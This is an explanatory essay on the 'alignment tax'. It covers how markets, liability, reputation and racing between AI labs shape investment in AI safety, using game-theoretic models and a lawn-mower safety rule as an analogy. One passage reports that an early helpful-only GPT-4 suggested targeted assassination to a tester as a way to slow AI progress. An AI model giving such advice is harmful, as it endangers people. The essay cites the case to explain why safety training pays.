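# When safety measures cost capability: how buyers, regulators and competitors respond, and what this implies for the alignment tax

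## What a safety cost is and what the alignment tax means

A safety measure can make a product slower, more expensive or less capable, or delay its release. Its safety cost is the performance, money or time lost. Cars, medicines, aircraft, computer chips and artificial intelligence all carry such costs. AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost of a system that tries to do what people want, compared with one built without that care. Economists have long argued over how markets respond to safety costs, and people who work on AI policy have taken up the argument because it bears on whether a careful AI company can survive competition from a careless one.

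The power lawn mower is a household example of a safety cost. In 1979 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission voted for a rule on walk-behind mowers. The user must hold a control on the handle to keep the blade running, and the blade must stop within three seconds of release. Restarting it takes a second, separate action, according to the agency's *Requirements for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers, 16 C.F.R. Part 1205*. This makes the mower less convenient for anyone who stops to move a branch. In its announcement, *Vote For Safety Standard for Walk Behind Power Lawn Mowers*, the Commission counted 77,000 blade injuries a year and expected the rule to prevent about 60,000 of them.

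Part of the cost was lost performance. In its *Findings* (1979, reprinted 2013), the Commission conceded that the new mowers might be heavier, need more maintenance and take slightly longer to use, and that a blade clutch might be hard to engage in very heavy grass. It still expected the mowers to be more useful overall, partly because a clutch helps keep the engine from stalling.

The average mower also cost about $35 more, or $4.40 for each year of its life. The increase ranged from about 7% of the price for some self-propelled models to about 30% for the petrol push mower with a manual starter.

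Mower makers had about three years to redesign their products, since the standard applies to rotary mowers made after June 30, 1982 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2015). The old designs stayed on sale in the meantime, so no buyer had to wait for a mower, but the delay harmed people who cut themselves on the old machines. Where testing has to finish before a product goes on sale, as with a new medicine, customers have to wait, and that delay can outweigh the other two costs.

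The Commission also worried that users might disable the control if it stopped the blade by killing the engine, because they would have to pull the starter cord again after every pause. As first written, the rule therefore allowed engine-stopping only on mowers with a powered restart, which cost buyers more but made the control less annoying.

### The alignment tax

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained the term "alignment tax" in a talk in August 2019 and credited the idea to the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano wanted an AI that was competent and robustly tried to do what he wanted, but he might be tempted to compromise where these two aims conflicted. He described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", as quoted in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry.

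Paul Christiano used the term "alignment tax" fairly narrowly. His overview slide, posted as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), separates making AI aligned from making it competent and from coping with its effects on the world, and the researcher Rohin Shah noted in a comment that the tax applies only to the alignment part. On that reading, work that keeps an aligned system from making mistakes is ordinary engineering and not part of the tax. Later writers use the term more broadly and also count content filters and other safeguards.

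LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all its performance, so alignment is impossible in practice and the choice is between an unaligned system and none. The entry places reality somewhere between. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) disputes the lower limit, arguing that alignment work could make a system more capable than it was before. The mower clutch that stops the engine from stalling is a simple example of a safety measure that improves performance.

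Christiano distinguishes two responses to the tax. One is to pay it, which means that companies and governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The EA Forum's entry on the subject adds that people might bring this about by persuading individual developers or helping a group of them coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax, either by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or by making existing ones easier to align, so that a developer with only a moderate interest in safety might pay it. The mower rule did some of both. It made every manufacturer pay, and with the powered restart it reduced the part of the cost that users would have resented most.

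Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI at the time, broke the tax down further in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax exists when the aligned model scores lower on some capability than the unaligned model did. Leike suggests measuring it in computing power: how much more does the aligned model have to spend on its answers to get back to the old score? If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, it costs twice as much to run, which is a tax of 100%. Suppose it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one attempt on the rest. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 attempts per task, a tax of 30%. (Leike's own figure for this case is 40%, because he counts the first attempt as extra.)

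A development tax is the effort of aligning a model, such as researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate answers. It depends little on the model's size. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost.

A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a raw model into one aligned well enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three with data and code to reuse. Leike doubted that the time would stay this short, because more capable models will eventually need alignment methods that nobody has built yet.

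How much tax a developer can bear depends on what the model is for. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive for a model sold to programmers, who can easily switch suppliers. He thought a much higher tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research inside a company. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%, which a company could plausibly afford.

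Kokotajlo (2020) had earlier made nearly the same three-way split from the competitor's side. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, he compares a system with its rivals on performance, cost and date, and argues that the importance of each depends on the contest. If the first AI project past some threshold improves so fast that it gains a decisive lead, a rival system that is twice as capable and half the price but arrives 100 days later has lost. If AI instead takes over the economy gradually across decades, 100 days hardly matter, and a small handicap in price or quality has years to affect the outcome.

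These calculations mostly treat the tax as uniform, but it doesn't have to be. In *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026), Ozzie Gooen proposes keeping very expensive, heavily vetted AI agents for the few tasks that could end in catastrophe. If 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much and the rest cost the same, the total rises by roughly 10%. The plan depends on knowing in advance which actions belong to the 0.1%. Gooen thinks some are fairly obvious, such as developing frontier models, and points out that companies already let only a few trusted employees access their bank accounts. The approach looks weaker against harm that builds up over millions of ordinary requests.

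### A cost that changes with capability

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the tax as a curve rather than the single number per system used so far. For each level of capability C that a dangerous technology reaches, some level of safety S averts the danger. If both are measured by what people have spent on them, the safety tax at that level of capability is the ratio of S to C.

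Some problems are "once-and-done", so S levels off. Noisy signals, for example, stopped being much of a problem after engineers worked out error-correcting codes. In computer security, S keeps climbing because each advance in the underlying systems opens new routes of attack. Most cases combine the two patterns, since even error-correcting codes always reduce efficiency a little.

Cotton-Barratt expects the alignment tax typically to start low, while the technology is too weak to do much damage, then rise to a peak and settle at a long-run level once people have done the research. He guesses that the height of the peak matters most for whether the world manages to pay the tax. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to pay, while one that at some point requires a thousand times as much spending on safety as on capability would take very serious coordination. A peak is also harder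 to handle if it arrives suddenly or lasts a long time.

Safety is also a matter of degree, so each level of accepted risk has its own curve, and a society that tolerates less risk sits on a higher one. For a well-understood hazard the curves lie close together, so a little more redundancy adds a lot of safety. For AI they may lie far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Two people can therefore agree on every technical fact and still disagree about the size of the alignment tax, because they accept different levels of risk.

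In a follow-up, *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately smarter than humans. Earlier systems have few ways to cause a global catastrophe, and by the time much stronger ones arrive, researchers will probably have learned how to supervise them. AI can also raise the required tax by automating capability research sooner than safety research, or lower it by doing the reverse. He says he is not very confident in this account. If it's roughly right, a tax measured on today's models is a poor guide to the tax at the peak.

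### When a buyer accepts the cost

The alignment tax covers only the losses from a safety measure, not its benefits. Whether anyone will accept those losses depends on what harm the measure prevents and who would otherwise suffer it.

Private harm is expected harm to the person who buys or uses the product, and external harm is expected harm to anyone else. The distinction matters because buyers can respond to private harm by buying less, while strangers have no purchase to withhold. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that firms often have a reason to make products safer even without the threat of lawsuits, since products that hurt their customers may lose sales. They treat liability to strangers separately.

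Suppose a safety measure costs the buyer *t* in lost performance, money and time, and prevents harm to the buyer worth *b* and harm to others worth *e*. The buyer accepts the measure if their estimate of *b* is greater than *t*. Society gains if *b* + *e* is greater than *t*.

Suppose a measure has *t* = 30, *b* = 40 and *e* = 25, but the buyer underestimates the danger and perceives a *b* of only 20. The buyer refuses, since 20 is less than 30. The measure would have prevented harm worth 65 at a cost of 30, so the refusal wastes 35. In this case information is enough to fix the problem, because a buyer who learns from a crash test or a published accident record that *b* is 40 will accept the measure out of self-interest.

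If the cost stays at 30 and the total harm at 65, but *b* is 10 and *e* is 55, society still stands to gain 35. This buyer also refuses, and better information wouldn't change that, because accepting would leave them 20 worse off. Unless the buyer cares enough about strangers to pay for their protection, someone else has to make up the difference or require the measure.

Liability can also make users bear the harm they do to others. If they had to pay for it in full, they would weigh *e* like any other expense. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2004) finds that this is efficient when users can afford to pay. When they can't, and are otherwise alike, the best rule makes the manufacturer cover the shortfall. Almost no user could pay for a catastrophe, so for the worst harms *e* stays largely external unless the law also holds the manufacturer liable.

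The mower comes close to the first example. The Commission expected the whole rule to save $211 million a year in injury costs. Spread over the 5.4 million mowers sold in a year, that is about $39 each, against a price increase of $35. Most of the harm was presumably private, and buyers probably underrated it, since the Commission found that some of the injured had wrongly believed that the task they were doing would keep their hands and feet clear of the blade. But the margin is small, and the blade control alone would cost $167 million a year and save $165 million. The case for the blade control therefore depends on pain and suffering, which the Commission left out of the sum but which is substantial when there are 6,800 finger amputations a year to prevent.

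Those savings also assume that people stay careful. Users who feel protected may take more risks, which economists call offsetting behaviour, and that reduces *b*. The Commission required a warning label partly to keep owners of the safer mowers from becoming complacent.

Three views of how markets respond to safety costs rest on different beliefs about these quantities. One is that competition erodes safety, because much of the harm is external and a company that pays to prevent it loses business to one that doesn't. Another is that buyers pay for safety, because the harm that matters to them is private and they can learn to see it. The third is that required safety measures can cost more than they save, because regulators underestimate *t*, especially the cost of delay, or overestimate *b* and *e*. The disagreement is over how much of the harm is private, how well buyers perceive it, whether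 careless rivals take customers from careful companies, and how often *b* + *e* does not exceed *t* for a required measure.

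## The view that competition erodes safety

Suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to spend six months testing a new model before release. If both test, each earns 3. If both skip the tests, each earns 1, because an accident that would hurt the whole industry becomes more likely. If only one skips them, it takes the other's customers and earns 4, while the other earns nothing. Each company earns more by skipping, whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both skip and earn 1, although they would both prefer that both test and earn 3. Hockey players who played without helmets but favoured a rule requiring them were in the same position.

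The argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't require anyone to be reckless or wrong about the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) takes it further by modeling firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Once the market is large enough, the firms in the model keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda's explanation, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. That would explain why some company leaders warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology.

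### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so added safety slows the team by an equal amount, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't affect that risk.

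Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *h*, where *h* is hostility. At *h* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *h* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* reflects how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If *µ* is 10, a team gains one point by dropping every precaution, while differences in skill are often several points. If *µ* is close to 0, skill hardly matters, and the teams take no precautions.

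Take two teams with *µ* = 1.5 and *h* = 1. Team A has a capability of 1.0 and team B has 0.8.

Suppose first that neither team knows any capability, even its own. They then choose the same safety level. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *h* to it. The drawback is an extra disaster risk of ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *sh*/*µ* = 1/2, which gives *s* = 0.75. A wins, and the risk of disaster is 25%.

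If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the result changes. A weak team seldom wins, so its own recklessness seldom harms it, and a stronger team has to allow for a reckless rival. In equilibrium each team sets its safety at half its capability, which is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. A still wins, but the risk is now 50%.

If both teams know everything, only the gap of 0.2 matters. When A's safety is *s*, B can overtake A by setting its own safety 0.2 lower. Overtaking is worth *s* − 0.2 to B, while letting A win is worth (1 − *h*)*s*. A therefore has to keep *s* down to 0.2/*h*, which is 0.2 here, so that B gains nothing by overtaking. A wins again, and the risk of disaster is 80%.

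Knowledge did so much damage here because the teams were close. With capabilities of 1.4 and 0.3, B couldn't catch A even by dropping every precaution. If both teams knew this, A could afford total safety. If A knew only its own capability, it would choose 0.7 and run a 30% risk. Averaged over all the capabilities that two or more teams might have, the formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster at *µ* = 1.5:

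| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *h* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *h* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *h* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge depends on how hostile the teams are to each other, and the order reverses in the bottom row. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At *µ* = 5 and *h* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

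Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case roughly described AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. It is a poor description of companies that can test one another's released models.

In this race the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. A better performance improves a competitor's odds of winning by an amount that depends on a parameter *m*, called decisiveness. At *m* = 6, a competitor with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. Competitors gain less by cutting corners when the race is less decisive, so risk usually falls. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races, above roughly *m* = 6 in the case the paper plots.

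They illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly in response. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the model, but they picked it as an illustration, so it is a weak test of the model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster, which is closer to an industry where several companies run powerful models at once. Each competitor then takes less care, because its own precautions only partly protect it.

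### When developers underinvest, and when they can cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked when ordinary companies would fall into this trap. They define responsible development as keeping the risk of harm at a level most people would tolerate, based on evidence most people would accept. This can require a company to give up some lucrative products and the advantage of being first, in addition to bearing the usual safety costs.

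A company recovers these costs only if customers, courts or regulators reward it for its care. Askell and colleagues think those rewards are weaker in AI than in most industries. Most buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, so they can't choose to pay more for a safer one. It was also unclear who would be liable when an autonomous system hurt a member of the public. If the harm falls on people other than its customers, the company may lose nothing.

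They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and the numbers at the start of this section can be used to show how these work. High trust, where each company expects the other to run its tests, doesn't help with the original numbers, because a company certain that its rival will test still earns more by skipping its own tests. Now add their condition of low advantage, so that a company that skips the tests while its rival runs them earns 2.5 instead of 4. If a company believes its rival will test with probability *p*, it expects to earn 3*p* by testing and 2.5*p* + (1 − *p*) by skipping. Testing is better once *p* exceeds two-thirds.

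Low exposure means that a careful company loses less when its rival cheats. If it keeps 0.5 instead of nothing, the level of trust it needs drops to one-half. The other two conditions, a larger shared gain when both companies are careful and a larger shared loss when neither is, also reduce the trust it needs.

Their proposals, which follow from this list, are to correct false beliefs about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of the work to oversight, and reward companies that meet higher standards. Some of this is easy. Reducing what a company gains from a head start is much harder, and in this example trust has no value without that change.

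### Cheaper safety can buy more capability

Making safety inexpensive may not be enough to escape the trap. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) asks how this could happen. In its hypothetical scenario, researchers discover an inexpensive way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government how to do it. Several years later, the systems in use are just as risky as before.

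Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how competition can erode a safety gain. Suppose that a model with a capability score of 100 carries a 10% risk of disaster, and that a safety discovery cuts this risk to 5%, while a model scoring 130 now carries a 10% risk. A company that accepted a 10% risk to keep up with its rivals can now sell the more capable model at the same risk, and once one company does this, the others have to follow. Competition between companies can therefore cancel all of a safety gain, whereas offsetting behaviour by users usually cancels only part of it.

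If companies are already building the most capable model they can, however, they cannot reach a score of 130, and the risk falls to 5%. Oddly, a small safety improvement helps most when companies care little about safety, because those companies have already pushed performance to its limit. Modeling Cooperation concedes that a safety discovery might also raise that limit, which would undo some of the benefit. Total risk can even rise in the group's model, but the group considers this very unlikely in practice.

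### What the models of 2026 change

Most of the older models have one winner and one moment of choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies instead earn profits continuously and can change their development speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a fraction *g* of their top speed. Whenever the leading company's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

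If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the risk from racing is lower than that, both are better off racing, and they race. A company whose rival will race regardless gains more by racing, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. It is better off slowing down only when the risk exceeds this second figure. When the risk is between the two figures, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable, and each company does what it expects the other to do.

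In one of their examples, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. If both companies keep pace with safety, the value to each is 0.400 times its current rate of profit, compared with 0.345 if both race. But a company with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it alone slows down until its rival catches up. It therefore races, and both companies end up worse off than if they had both kept pace with safety.

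This limits the claim that companies race against their own wishes to cases of intermediate risk. At high risk, they have reason to hold back anyway. At low risk, neither company regrets racing, and any objection has to come from outsiders, because Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profit.

Information also has a different effect in their model, where openness makes restraint easier to sustain, so they suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies. If companies can hide new AI models for a while before releasing them, one that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut safety and no chance to respond to later cuts. The repeated model seems closer to companies that release AI models every few months. Armstrong's may still fit a final sprint, if there is one.

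Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race among three AI labs to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Delay lowers the risk because safety knowledge builds up in the meantime.

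Labs deciding jointly would accept another month of delay if it cut cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by 0.0025. A racing lab requires a cut of 0.083, which is 33 times as large. Part of the difference arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Most of it arises because a month's head start takes some of the rivals' chances of winning the prize.

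The risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. If one of three labs nearly stops its capability research, the others cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That 18-point drop is about a quarter of the reduction from all three slowing down together. The University of Chicago describes a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, in which rivals slow down too when a lab makes a convincing commitment to do so. In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the prize relative to what every surviving lab keeps.

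Gan also finds the effect that Trager and colleagues warned about, but in a milder form. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and labs keep their old speed, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. But the labs speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tried, this speedup cancelled 26–34% of the reduction in risk.

Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the speed the scenario assumed. The model therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be if labs were racing that fast, but not whether the prize makes real labs race. Gan also assumed a danger of 75%. When Gan lowers it to 25%, the prize explains, on average, less than half of the gap between racing and joint restraint.

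### How much depends on the assumptions

Most of these models reward whoever is ahead, and the older ones have a single prize. In real markets, latecomers can often benefit by copying the leader's research and avoiding its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this may outweigh the benefit of being first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may release too early to get ahead, but may also wait in order to learn from their rivals' experience. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the United States and China are not in a race at all.

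Askell and colleagues reply that even an endless race puts pressure on safety, as long as being ahead brings at least a moderate advantage. Two newer models support this: in Fudenberg and Koh's, companies race with no finish line, and in Gan's, a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals still wins only 55% of the time.

Some safety measures also improve performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of models that reason in writing before they answer, which makes them both more capable and easier to oversee. Competition doesn't threaten such a measure, since a company gains by adopting it. DeepMind still expects other safe designs to reduce performance, which puts them at risk from competition.

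Another simplification is that safety knowledge arrives at a fixed rate, however much companies spend. Fudenberg and Koh assume this, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the same assumption among its limitations. Under this assumption, a company can't pull ahead on safety by investing in it.

The absence of customers is harder to defend. Armstrong's teams have none, and Gan leaves revenue from customers out of the labs' payoff. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes them indirectly, by assuming that a team that ignores safety may be found out, after which nobody adopts its product. Suppose the market is worth 100 per round, teams share it in proportion to their speed, precautions cost 10, and skipping them makes a team 1.5 times as fast. Against a careful rival, a careful team earns 50 − 10 = 40, while a careless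 one earns 60 if it isn't found out and nothing if it is. Leaving aside any final prize, a careless team earns more on average only if the chance of exposure is below one-third. We need evidence on whether real customers find out, and whether they leave when the victims are strangers.

Most of these models also omit liability. The omission is serious for ordinary accidents but matters less for the catastrophes the models describe, which no company could pay for. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies bore society's losses as well as their own.

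All of these companies are also assumed to care only about winning or profit. Askell and colleagues don't find this assumption plausible and use it as a kind of worst case. They even worry that treating companies this way could help make it true.

Experiments offer limited evidence of how people behave under this sort of pressure. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game by Domingos and Han in which a safe choice moves a company forward by 1, while an unsafe choice moves it forward by 1.5 but can make it lose everything it has earned. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with human players in which people who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also reacted to their opponent's last move. In Domingos and Han's game, the risk affects only the company that takes it, so games like it can show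 how falling behind affects risk-taking but reveal little about how readily people endanger outsiders.

### What the view predicts

If competition erodes safety, companies should cut their safety margins when a new rival enters or an old one catches up, and a company with a secure lead should keep its margins longer. A company that has just fallen behind should be among the first to cut, but one with no hope of catching up may not bother. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a weak laggard holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

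If competition erodes safety, we would also expect companies to cut protections against harm to third parties, and against rare disasters that buyers can't foresee, before anything that protects the buyer. When a safety method becomes less burdensome, they would use much of the gain to release sooner or build something more capable. They would make their safety promises conditional on what rivals do, for example by rewriting a safety framework so that they can match a less careful competitor. They would also support rules that bind everyone while refusing to go first.

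It would count against the view if companies with close rivals kept up expensive protection for outsiders year after year with no law requiring it, or if careful companies regularly won customers from careless ones. A cut in safety spending is weak evidence for the view by itself, since the measure may not have been worth its cost. The evidence is stronger when a company thought the measure worthwhile but dropped it because of a rival.

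Fudenberg and Koh's result makes this view harder to test. Companies that race while the danger is low might stop once it is high and everyone can see it, so evidence from today's products may not apply to more dangerous ones.

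## The view that buyers will pay for safety

Most of the race models leave out customers, whose willingness to pay for safety can reverse the incentive to cut it. Suppose a guard on a power saw costs 30 to build and is worth 40 to the owner in prevented injuries. A maker who adds the guard and raises the price by 35 earns an extra 5, and a buyer who understands the danger is also 5 better off. A rival who leaves the guard off must cut its price by at least 5 to keep that buyer, so competition pushes makers to add the guard.

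The market can reward safety even when buyers know little about the danger, as long as someone better informed has to pay for accidents. Suppose a saw guard costs 30 and prevents injuries that would cost 40. If courts make the manufacturer pay for injuries, it saves money by fitting the guard. If an insurer pays, it can charge 40 less to cover a guarded saw, so the owner sees the cost of the danger in the premium.

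Buyers can easily see a guard, but they can't tell whether a maker tested the blade for hidden cracks. For the many safety measures that buyers can't easily see, the view relies heavily on the maker's reputation.

### What keeps a seller honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when reputation alone is enough to make firms keep their promises about quality. They assumed that no court or regulator enforces these promises and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. They also made reputation as powerful as possible by assuming that if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and never trusts it again.

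Even then, reputation doesn't give a firm a reason to do the job properly at the ordinary competitive price. If the price only just covers the cost of doing the job properly, the firm makes no profit on future sales and loses nothing when customers leave. Buyers therefore have to pay a premium above that cost, which Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money", so that the firm has future profits to lose.

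A simplified version shows how large the premium must be. Suppose a seller can save *g* per period by skimping on safety, and buyers find out after *n* periods and leave for good. An honest seller earns a premium *p* in every period. A skimping seller earns *p* + *g* until buyers find out, and nothing afterwards. At the end of period *n*, with an interest rate of *r*, the savings from skimping have grown to *g*((1 + *r*)^*n* − 1)/*r*. The future premiums that the seller has lost are worth *p*/*r*. Honesty pays if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which requires

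*p* ≥ *g*((1 + *r*)^*n* − 1).

With *g* = 10 and an interest rate *r* of 5%, the premium must be at least 0.5 if discovery takes one period, 2.8 if it takes five, and about 16.5 if it takes twenty. At an interest rate of 10%, the premium for twenty periods rises to about 57, so keeping a company honest takes a much larger premium if it badly needs money now.

The buyer has to pay for both the measure and the premium. Suppose the measure costs the seller 10 per period and is worth 20 to the buyer. If discovery takes one period, the buyer pays 10.5 and both sides gain. If it takes fifteen periods or more, the price exceeds 20 and the buyer is better off with the less safe product, even though the measure is worth twice what it costs.

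Rare failures are harder to deter, because a seller who skimps may never be caught. If skimping has a 1-in-20 chance per period of causing a failure that exposes it, the required premium is *rg* divided by that chance, or 10. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the required premium is 500. Reputation therefore protects people well from a restaurant that makes its customers ill the same night, but poorly from a dam that would fail only in a once-a-century flood.

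Competition doesn't eliminate the premium, because buyers in the model know that a seller charging a lower price would have nothing to lose by cheating. New firms compete by spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as signs and brand advertising. Klein and Leffler treat this spending as collateral that a firm loses if it cheats and its customers leave, and eventually the premium gives firms only a normal return on it. An expensive advertisement can therefore reassure buyers even if it contains no information about the product.

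Aspirin sales are one piece of evidence that buyers will pay for safety. Unbranded products had 7% of the market for regular aspirin but only 1% of the market for children's aspirin. Parents apparently paid more for assurance because a bad product would do a child more harm, though the figures don't show that the branded aspirin was any safer.

Reputation also keeps a firm honest only if the firm has future sales to lose. If everyone knows which period will be a firm's last, no premium can keep it honest in that period. Buyers will expect it to cheat then and won't pay a premium, which removes its reason to be honest in the period before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. An AI company that expected a decisive final sprint would be close to this position. Buyers must also know which firm to blame for a failure, since otherwise one firm's failure reduces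 sales across the industry.

Other conditions favour the large AI companies. A firm that expects its sales to grow has more to lose, so a smaller premium is enough to make safety worthwhile. A firm with many products can lose customers for all of them after one scandal.

### When the safer AI is the better product

Some safety work pays for itself. An "alignment windfall" is an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful future AI and to raise its profits within 3 to 12 months. Unlike a negative alignment tax, which concerns capability, a windfall concerns profit, so a measure that makes a model slightly slower can still qualify if customers will pay more for the result.

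The usual example of safety work that buyers will pay for is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, trained only to be helpful, suggested targeted assassination to a tester as a way to slow AI progress. OpenAI could hardly have sold that version, so the training that changed this behaviour was commercially worthwhile. Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, splits research tasks into small steps that people can check. Its users' reputations depend on the answers, so making the system easier to supervise also makes it a better product.

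Companies can pursue only the windfalls they know about, however, and one that discovers a windfall has a commercial reason to keep it secret.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) contains a cautious form of this argument. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its alignment techniques are often "economically valuable" and thinks demonstrating this may encourage developers to invest more in safety. It concedes that other techniques may be inefficient, or useful only once systems are more capable. It warns that rapid progress may trigger races in which companies deploy untrustworthy systems.

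Anthropic's leaders have gone further, arguing that business customers buy reliability and safety together. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Fortune (2023) that many early customers were businesses that cared a lot about a model not doing anything unpredictable or making up facts. Daniela Amodei, its president, told a Stanford audience in a conversation released by McDowell (2026) that "it's actually really good for business to be safe". She said that safety and business success were completely aligned until recently, but that she now sees a tension because customers want new models before Anthropic understands the risks well enough to release them.

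The claim is most convincing for failures that the customer notices. A bank that uses an AI model to summarise contracts will soon come across an invented clause, and the bank itself bears the harm. A filter that stops a stranger from designing a virus does much less for the bank, and a rival could offer the same reliability without the filter. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Dario Amodei as saying that rivals do sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology safeguards as a selling point against it. Sales figures can't settle whether buyers pay for safety, since Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, attributes Claude's success with businesses largely to better performance on tasks such as coding.

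### The race to the top

Anthropic also hopes to change how its rivals behave, a strategy Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top". In a post that Constantin quotes, he argues that Anthropic can "raise the bar for the entire industry" by proving that a company can develop AI responsibly. If a careful company does well, customers and job applicants may start to expect the same care from its rivals, and regulators can cite it as proof that a higher standard is practical. Rivals then copy the careful company out of self-interest. In Fortune (2025), Amodei gives the example of Anthropic's safety framework, which was the first of its kind and which Anthropic published partly so that others would follow.

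Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works only if the careful company is at the frontier. Critics think this requirement defeats the strategy's purpose. Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, argues that the company's belief that it must stay ahead has sped up the race (reported in Faisal 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*).

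Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October 2026 by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. Constantin reports that in one of them, Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but delayed general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks the delay probably gave up much of a lead of several months. If he's right, the list is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept the alignment tax, but poor evidence that customers make up the loss. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei told an interviewer the safety work makes commercial pressure "even harder" to handle.

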